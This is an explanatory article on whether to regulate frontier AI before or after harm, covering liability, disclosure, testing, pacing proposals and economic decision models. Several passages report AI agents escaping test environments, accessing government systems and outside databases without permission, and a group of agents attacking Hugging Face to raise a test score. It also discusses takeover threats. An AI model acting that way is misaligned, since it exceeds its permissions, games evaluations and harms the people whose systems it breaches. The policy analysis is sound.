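# Regulating advanced AI before or after harm, and who should oversee it

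## What it means to regulate AI before or after harm

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, official checks and court remedies that try to limit the harm the most capable AI systems may do. Some measures apply before harm occurs, as when a government requires a company to report on a system, test it or get approval for it. Others follow harm, as when a court orders compensation or a legislature passes a new law. Lawyers call the first kind ex ante, or proactive, regulation and the second ex post, or reactive, regulation.

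Choosing whether to regulate before or after harm is difficult because AI changes faster than evidence about it accumulates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. The risks are already real. In the year after California passed its frontier AI law, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission.

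### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and interpret images, whereas older systems usually did one job. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) say that they and other experts introduced the term "frontier model" in July 2023. Their definition also specified that the model could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software and evading human control.

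Nobody can measure such abilities before a model exists, so lawmakers have often used the size of the training run as a substitute. They count FLOP, the arithmetic operations that computers perform during training. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026). Computing power is a crude measure of risk because it only approximates what a model can do, as Anderljung and Korinek concede, and the risk doesn't depend only on the model's abilities.

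A model goes through several stages before it reaches the public. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a program on specialised chips, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program responds well. The developer then refines and tests the model, and its own staff may use it before any customer does. This internal use also carries risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British House of Commons, notes that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. It lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in British arrangements.

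A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, and can then watch for abuse, change the safeguards or switch the service off. Or it can publish the weights, so that anybody can download the model and run it privately. Publishing the weights is practically irreversible, and people who download the model may be able to remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's openly published models using less than $200 of technical resources.

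Few companies build frontier models because computing power is expensive and skilled researchers are scarce. Anderljung and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power behind notable AI systems grew 4.2-fold every year, and in January 2024 they expected that a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power alone. A rule for frontier developers therefore applies to only a handful of rich firms, although the cost of complying may make it harder for newcomers to join them.

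Each new AI ability is limited to a few companies only for a while. For example, an openly available model matched OpenAI's language model GPT-3 about two years after GPT-3 was released. Rules that address a dangerous ability before it causes harm are likely to achieve the most during that period, while a government has only a few companies to regulate.

### The scale from reactive to proactive

Proactive and reactive regulation are the ends of a scale, and what separates them is the event that puts a company in the wrong. Under a purely proactive rule, a company that skips a compulsory safety test has broken the law even if its model never harms anyone. Under a purely reactive rule, the company owes nothing until harm occurs. From the reactive end to the proactive end, the main instruments are:

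- Liability: after harm, a court makes the responsible company pay compensation.
- Voluntary promises: a company announces safety measures in advance, and no law punishes it for dropping them.
- Disclosure duties: the law obliges a company to publish or report what it knows about its models and their risks.
- Testing: officials or outside experts examine a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, usually before release.
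- Licensing: the law forbids an activity or product until a government approves it.
- Bans: the law forbids a system or a use of it altogether, whatever precautions the company takes.

The distinction between regulating before and after harm is rough. Liability applies after harm, but a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Voluntary promises concern future conduct but carry no legal force. eNCA reports that the heads of major AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". A disclosure law may require a company to publish its safety plans before anything happens and to report accidents afterward.

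Governments usually combine regulatory tools. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, and further rules cover who may fly it, how airlines maintain it and where it can land. California's legislature tried a wide combination for AI in 2024 with SB 1047. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the bill would have required outside audits and a shutdown mechanism, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed the narrower SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the law's main duties, which include reporting critical safety incidents and publishing a safety framework. In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangers it tests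 for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level.

### Five tasks, followed through one danger

Wherever it falls on the scale, an oversight system has five tasks: noticing a risk, setting a requirement, checking that companies meet it, intervening when they do not, and correcting mistakes. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into computer networks. An operator types in the name of a hospital, and the model finds a previously unknown flaw in the hospital's software, writes a program to exploit it, and copies the patient records.

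In a proactive system, the developer has to check before release whether a model can break into computer networks. Its staff test the model on practice networks, and if it succeeds, the law requires them to tell a government office, which may run its own tests. Testers can still miss an ability. Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step. The ability to break into networks could stay hidden in the same way. In a reactive system, officials learn of the danger after a break-in. The victim, such as a hospital, calls the police, and investigators eventually connect the attack with the model, if the traces allow it. Reports of near misses fall between the two, since something has gone wrong but nobody has been harmed yet. The British government is considering how to collect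 them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Once officials know of the model's hacking ability, they need a rule about it. A proactive rule might restrict the model to vetted security teams until software makers have repaired the flaws it finds. Anderljung and Korinek recommend letting defenders patch their systems before hackers can get the model. To draft such a rule, officials must decide in advance how much hacking ability is too much, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among its ten gaps. The reactive requirement is more general. Hacking is already a crime, and a court can decide after the attack whether the developer took reasonable care. The judge has the facts of a real case, which the drafters of an advance rule would lack,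 but the developer had to guess beforehand what the court would expect.

Proactive checks take place before the company releases the model. The developer hands over its test results, and inspectors repeat some of the tests. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggest a "safety case", in which the company must show a regulator that the system poses no unacceptable risk. They place the burden of proof on the company because the industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator. Duties imposed in advance do not always come with such checks. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California holds companies to their own commitments with no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. In a reactive system, checks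 take place during an investigation or a lawsuit. Lawyers obtain the developer's test records and internal messages and ask what the staff knew. They may investigate more thoroughly than an inspector would, but they examine only one incident, and only if somebody sues or prosecutes.

Officials intervene proactively by refusing approval, postponing the release or limiting who may use the model. They need legal power to do this, even when they have good information about the danger. Anderljung and Korinek warned in January 2024 that if the US Commerce Department learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without adequate safeguards, it was not clear what the government could do. In a reactive system, police pursue the attacker, and a court or agency orders the developer to suspend the service or pay a fine. The effect depends on how the model was released. A company can switch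 off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the weights, no order will remove every copy from other people's machines, and the attacks can continue. Intervention before release may therefore be the only kind that works for downloadable models.

The two systems tend to make opposite mistakes, which are corrected in different ways. A proactive regulator may hold back a model that hospitals needed to defend themselves against break-ins. Nobody can point to the break-ins the model would have prevented, so the mistake may go unnoticed unless the law makes officials review their thresholds and lets companies appeal. A reactive system errs by leaving the hospital unprotected. The harm is then visible and may lead to compensation and a stricter law, but no court can make the patient records private again. Even supporters of advance rules expect to revise them. Anderljung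 and Korinek would reduce the regulatory burden if AI proved less risky than they feared, and they accept that policy could become more reactive if progress slowed.

### When to act, who should act, and what to leave to private parties

Arguments about AI regulation often treat three separate questions as one: when to act, which public body should act, and how much of the work to hand to private parties. Two legislators may agree that somebody must test the hacking model before release and still disagree about whether the testers should work for the federal government, California or a private laboratory. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, draws a related distinction between the actors who might govern AI and the levers available to them.

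American disputes over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, are mainly about which public body should regulate AI. eNCA reports that Trump has pushed to block state AI laws and that Congress has repeatedly refused to override them. A supporter of preemption may want strict advance rules for the whole country or no advance rules at all.

The role of private parties also varies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a state working group published in 2025, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". According to Ziosi, SB 53 follows this approach: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. The White House accord sets up oversight before harm that private parties mostly carry out, and it leaves more to the companies than SB 53 does. Its six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI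 and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The British government has its own experts to assess AI risks. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, says the government cannot rely solely on developers to assess these risks, and points to the more than 100 technical specialists at the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. But the institute is not a regulator, and it depends on developers' cooperation. The government has chosen who should test frontier models but has not yet decided whether a company may refuse.

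### Where governments stand in late 2026

None of the four main powers relies entirely on regulating AI before harm or entirely on regulating it afterwards. The US federal government relies chiefly on voluntary promises and testing. A June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order confers no authority to approve or block a launch, although officials did delay some releases during the year. California, New York and Illinois have gone further by passing disclosure laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) examines. The European Union has the most extensive advance rules in a single statute. Its AI Act bans some systems outright (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*), though European companies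 have won a delay for the rules on high-risk uses. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) judged the United Kingdom less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the United States. The UK still has no frontier AI statute, but in October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). China regulates many AI services in advance, through several sets of rules and a filing system. Its rules concentrate on data, content labelling and the protection of minors. Oxford China Policy Lab analysts quoted by eNCA believe that a general pause in AI development remains outside mainstream policy there.

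## When to act under uncertainty

Governments usually have the most control over a technology when they know the least about its effects. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early years, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). Later the need is obvious, but by then people depend on the technology, and changing it takes a great deal of time and money. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools that use language models and might be unable to give them up even if it became clear that they harm learning.

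Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless. According to Eguiluz and colleagues, the remedy was to act early with rules that adapt to new evidence.

Law can lag behind technology even when everybody sees the effects. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "pacing problem", legal scholars' term for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI developers.

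The lag is worse for legislation than for executive action, since American officials managed to delay some model releases within months in 2026. Lawmakers are also slow to repeal bad rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Slow lawmaking is therefore a reason to start early and to keep early rules easy to change.

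### The value of waiting to learn

Two economics papers from 1974 explain when it is better to delay a decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry studied irreversible investments. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. A survey next year will show whether the dam is worth 60 or minus 40 to society, which are equally likely. Building today is worth 10 on average, so the dam passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting a year loses electricity worth 5, but the government can then build only if the survey is favourable. Waiting is therefore worth 25 on average, which is half of 60, minus 5.

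Henry showed that a planner who treats the average outcome as certain will choose the irreversible option too often. Arrow and Fisher concluded that losing the chance to decide later is itself a reason against development. The argument depends on the development being permanent. If a government could remove a dam for free, it could build the dam today and take it down if a later survey was unfavorable.

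In debates about regulation, people often focus on the burden of a new rule and so advise governments to wait for evidence. Waiting makes sense when a court or a later law can repair the harm. When the harm would be irreversible, it makes more sense to restrict the technology while gathering evidence, because releasing it could do damage that no later rule can undo. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines a change as practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Publishing a model's weights comes close to meeting this definition.

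Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect, and that changing them may be costly. A government may therefore lose options by acting as well as by waiting, and must compare the two losses.

### A worked example

Six numbers are enough for a simple comparison:

- p is the chance that the technology is dangerous.
- q is the chance that, if it is dangerous, irreversible harm comes before the evidence.
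- H is the size of that harm.
- C is the benefit society loses while a rule binds.
- r is the chance that a needless rule stays in force.
- K is the later cost of a needless rule that stays.

A government that waits suffers the harm only if the technology is dangerous and the harm comes before the evidence, so its expected cost is pqH. A government that acts now prevents the harm but gives up C. If the technology was safe all along, which has a chance of 1 − p, the rule may stay anyway and cost K. Acting now is cheaper when

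pqH > C + (1 − p)rK

Let p be 0.1, q 0.3, H 1,000, C 10, r 0.5 and K 40. Waiting costs 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30, and acting costs 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 28, so the government should act. If q is only 0.2, waiting costs 20 and wins. The government can also wait but pay for monitoring, such as company reports, tests and expert staff. If monitoring costs 2 and halves q, it changes the comparison:

| Case | Act now | Wait | Wait and monitor |
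|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 | 28 | 30 | 17 |
| q = 0.2 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| q = 0.3, harm three times as large | 28 | 90 | 47 |
| q = 0.3, needless rule half as likely to stay | 19 | 30 | 17 |

The choice between acting and plain waiting is sensitive to small changes in q. The two are equally good when q is 0.28, and no expert could reliably tell a 28% chance from a 30% one. The case for monitoring is less sensitive. In the top row, monitoring is better than both alternatives as long as it lowers q by more than about 13%. Acting now is better than monitoring when the harm is larger than about 1,730, because even a halved chance of such a harm is too great a risk. The bottom row shows what an expiry date might achieve, since a rule that lapses unless lawmakers renew it is less likely to stay in force after it is no longer needed.

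The formula assumes that the rule prevents all of the harm, but with the first set of numbers, a rule that prevented less than about 93% of it would not be worth its cost. The formula also ignores harm that courts can compensate and the cost of any rule the government adopts after the evidence arrives.

Nobody can yet measure p, q or H for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty by comparing AI with medicine. When regulators worry that a new drug damages the liver, they already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Many possible AI disasters have never happened, and nobody has thought of some of them, so analysts have no complete list of events to assign probabilities to.

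Carpenter and colleagues suggest that teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the odds and losses. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A 2024 government questionnaire asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Doing this for AI would let others criticise the guesses behind p and H, although they would still be guesses.

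C is easier to estimate, because companies can record the staff time and delay that a rule causes. Analysts have to estimate r and K from the history of other technologies, and their estimates depend heavily on which technology they choose.

### Choosing a speed of adoption

The worked example treats the decision as a single yes or no, but in a model by Acemoglu and Lensman, two economists at MIT, society chooses how quickly to adopt a technology. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. If the new technology turns out to cause a disaster, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power, on the assumption that a more capable system does more harm when somebody misuses it.

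Society learns simply by watching time pass. Let μ be the estimated chance that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. While nothing happens, the estimate falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). It is best for a sector to switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (D − N)/(ρ − G)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the current risk of disaster, μλ, times the chance η that the sector is stuck with the technology, times the value of what the sector would lose. D is the yearly damage, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

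The best course is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up later. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, an average of 20 years before it strikes if it is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. In the 2.6% case, only about 3% of sectors would be using the new technology after 20 years, according to their formula.

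A technology that grows faster should spread more slowly, because the possible damage grows faster too and a short delay takes away little of the technology's long-run value. The 60-year figure needs some caution because it depends on assumed growth of 3.8%, just below the 4% discount rate, and the last term of the formula becomes enormous when G is so close to ρ. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth calls for faster adoption.

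Private companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it across sectors in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a simpler rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

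The most questionable assumption is that society learns at the same rate however much it uses the technology. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumed that people learn from adoption itself, and found that this generally favours faster adoption. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) also finds that liability and other remedies after harm work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes limited trials for some algorithms, after which the regulator decides whether to release or withdraw them. However, withdrawal would fail if the trial included publishing a model's weights.

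*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models companies that learn about a technology in two ways, by expanding it, which is risky because they cannot reverse the expansion, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. In the model, the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the technology may expand in each period and raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives. This policy gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much it ignores harm to others. A company that goes slower than the cap does no damage, because holding back keeps open the option to stop if bad news arrives.

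Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adaptive cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to enforce later. This answers part of the worry that rules are hard to change once made. But to set the cap, the regulator needs its own estimate of the danger and the harm, which nobody can measure.

### Why competing companies may not slow down

Companies share the risk of a disaster, so they have some reason to slow down even without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when this is enough. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms pause when they are level and only a little above the threshold, but race when they are far above it. A likely reason is that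 each further step in the model adds no more risk than the one before, so firms that have already gone far gain little by stopping. If so, voluntary restraint is most likely to work early.

Firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) argues that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

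Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how the race between AI companies affects the chance of catastrophe. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one company slowed down, its rivals would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would be lost. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would leave the chance at almost 54%. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race at all, because it doesn't limit the share of computing power that companies use to develop more capable models.

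Gan took the 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies from an illustrative example, not a forecast, by the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group favours slowing down, so results based on its example are not independent support for its proposals. The advantage of a common rule over one company's restraint is more credible because it follows from the rivalry between the companies.

### Permissionless innovation

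Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, has argued for "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock summarise it, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but leave companies free to develop AI. In the worked example, his position amounts to believing that p or q is low, or that C, r and K are high.

The history of nuclear power supports a high K. Winter and Bullock reject Thierer's conclusion, but they accept that heavy regulation arguably prevented the spread of cheap, clean nuclear energy. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. They also think the United States was right to leave the early internet largely unregulated. If K were 100 instead of 40, the loss would be 55 from acting now and 30 from waiting.

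Their main objection is that the case for permissionless innovation depends on doubts about how powerful AI will become. Hardly anybody would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons freely, and AI might one day have comparable military uses. A government that did not prepare might also panic later and regulate harshly or incompetently, which libertarians want to avoid.

A supporter of Thierer could answer that companies would still be liable for the damage they cause, and Gans shows that liability can be the better system. That is a strong reply for harm that money can repair, but for irreversible harm the supporter still has to show that p or q is low, which nobody has done.

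### The precautionary principle

The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might threaten public safety until its sponsor proves it harmless. No revolutionary technology could pass this test, so Winter and Bullock conclude that for the foreseeable future it would ban transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The strict version leaves out C and K. The European Union applies a milder version that weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate.

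Some scholars defend precaution by arguing that human extinction would be an infinite loss. If H is infinite in the worked example, immediate action is right for any p above zero. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits might also be infinite, since powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both are infinite, the formula gives no answer. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would continue the research. If a national rule prevented only half of the harm in the worked example, it would save 15 and cost 28.

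Precaution has a better defence that doesn't rely on infinite losses. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, even a risk-neutral planner adopts the technology slowly because some damage is irreversible. Any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small. This supports caution in dangerous uses while the evidence comes in, but not a ban that lasts until a company proves its product harmless.

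### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI now but postpone most of the regulation. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that officials need years to build the necessary skills. They therefore conclude that governments should start gathering information, hiring experts and obtaining flexible legal powers now. Bullock (2026) lists whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency rules among the first steps.

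This is the monitoring column of the worked example, which has the lowest cost in three of the four rows. Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, because even a small improvement in such an important transition would repay the expense. In the worked example, however, when q is 0.3, monitoring is the cheapest choice only if it costs less than 13.

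Winter and Bullock's appeal to enormous stakes also creates a difficulty for their case. If only the possible harm is enormous, a binding rule beats monitoring, as the row with triple harm shows. Monitoring keeps its advantage if the benefits at risk are just as large. With H, C and K all ten times larger, the loss is 280 from acting now, 300 from waiting and 152 from monitoring. The case for radical optionality therefore depends on believing that overregulation could do damage on the same scale as AI itself. Winter and Bullock do believe this, since they expect new technologies to benefit society in the long term.

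Bullock admits that libertarians may see the plan as giving the government power and trusting it not to invent reasons to use it. The government could still abuse that power, but companies may prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. People who favour strict rules object that preparation does not go far enough, and Bullock answers that it is still better than the status quo.

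The larger gap in the proposal is that it does not explain how officials would decide to stop preparing and start regulating. Monitoring lowers q only if officials respond to what they find. An office would not lower q if it received alarming test results but had no power to act on them, or if there were no agreement about which results were alarming enough to justify action.

### Pacing the frontier

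During 2026 several leading companies began to say that AI was advancing too quickly. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. The same week, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) said that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace. Then a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and later said AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt.

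*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, made the fullest case from inside the industry for acting early. Amodei wrote that AI had been helping to build its successors since roughly that summer, and that as a result AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

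Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Amodei calls current models a "gold mine" by comparison and argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the worked example, pacing allows more time for evidence to arrive before the harm, which lowers q, and for researchers to make the technology safer, which lowers p. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

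AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers four ways for the US government to slow development:

- Forbid companies to improve their frontier models for a time, including models they use only internally.
- Make companies spend most of their computing power on serving customers, perhaps 70%, and perhaps 25% on safety research whose results they publish.
- Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
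- Cap the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors.

The group considers the last option the best if governments can carry it out well, because it would let a company move faster whenever that was safe. It is also the easiest to corrupt, since a hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power is easier to check, but most of the extra time it provides comes early, when the danger is lower.

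The AI Futures Project's numerical example assumes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that a cap on risk would reduce this to about 40%. With three companies, this averages roughly 1% a month, which the group admits is high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the earlier worked example, waiting carried a 3% chance of irreversible harm, so the group's 75% is 25 times larger. Anyone who accepts that figure will favour acting now under almost any assumptions about cost, but the group chose its numbers for illustration and says it is highly uncertain.

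Critics worry that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The United States could slow down during that year and speed up again if China came close. Slowing down might widen the lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. This argument depends on a rough estimate of the lead, and a domestic slowdown could provide at most about a year of extra time.

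Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. When Amodei called for slower development, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest doesn't make his evidence wrong, but it makes limits that the leading companies set for themselves hard to trust. Since Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves little, both arguments support a common rule backed by a public authority.

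In Gan's model of computing power, a slower pace also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the computing power that research would eventually free. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any model. That is a substantial reduction, but the remaining risk is far higher than under the slow common pace in the racing model.

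### How much evidence to wait for

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) found empirical support for the employees' claim that AI was moving quickly towards fully automated AI research. It found less support for the claims about how much faster AI would then improve and whether severe risks would result. It still recommended preparing, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

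Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) says the existing evidence justifies more than preparation. The company had supported state laws that make developers publish their safety practices, but it now calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient". A month later, Bullock still put gathering information first and warned against restrictive rules.

The Hugging Face attack shows why people who agree on the facts can still disagree about policy. It shows that agents may attack targets nobody asked them to attack, which is a good reason to raise p. It is much weaker evidence about H, because the damage was minimal and Amodei's estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars is for a more capable group of agents in the future. A government that required evidence of damage on that scale before acting would have to wait for the disaster. It would be making the mistake that Carpenter and colleagues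 call the "Lucretius problem", which is to infer future risks only from past experience. But they don't want governments to believe every frightening story, and they expect that spelling out a scenario in detail will sometimes show how unlikely it is.

The evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. In the worked example, with q at 0.3, monitoring is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 1.3%. A binding rule is better than plain waiting only above about 9.4%, and better than monitoring only above about 16%. A government can therefore require modest evidence for reporting and testing, and much more for a limit on development. It should be more willing to accept a rule that expires than a permanent one, because a mistake would do less harm.

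Even an agreed standard of evidence may be hard to apply in time. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. They all favour moderate trials now, so that institutions learn how to pace aggressively later. The group also thinks waiting for the milestone is risky, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, AI may already have passed more dangerous ones.

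## Liability, insurance and laws passed after disasters

While a government waits for evidence before passing laws on AI, courts can still make a company pay for harm under tort law, the rules that decide when one party must compensate another for an injury.

If an attacker uses an AI model to copy a hospital's patient records, the hospital first has to discover that a model was involved, and then sue the developer. It usually has to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps by skipping a standard test of the model's hacking ability, and that this carelessness caused the break-in. If the hospital wins, the court orders the developer to pay for the loss. Other developers then test more thoroughly, because they learn of the judgment or their insurers raise their premiums. This extra testing does the most good, but it depends on all the earlier steps.

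Courts use two main standards. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares them with a short formula. Let x be the company's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. Society is best off when

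x + p(x)h

is as small as possible. Strict liability makes the company bear the whole sum, so it chooses the best x for its own sake. Negligence leads to the same x if the court sets its standard there, because a company that spends less risks paying damages and one that spends more gains nothing.

Negligence is harder for courts to apply than strict liability, because they must work out the right level of care and find out what the company did. A careful company also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit how widely it uses a risky technology. Courts find it hard to judge whether a company did enough research, so companies have little incentive under negligence to invent safer methods.

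Voluntary commitments by AI developers may have some legal force after an accident, even if no regulator enforces them beforehand. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may treat voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as evidence of reasonable practice. A developer that promised to follow such a standard and then ignored it would have difficulty justifying that to a jury.

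### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) examines when a society should control a danger through lawsuits and when through safety rules. The answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anybody will sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

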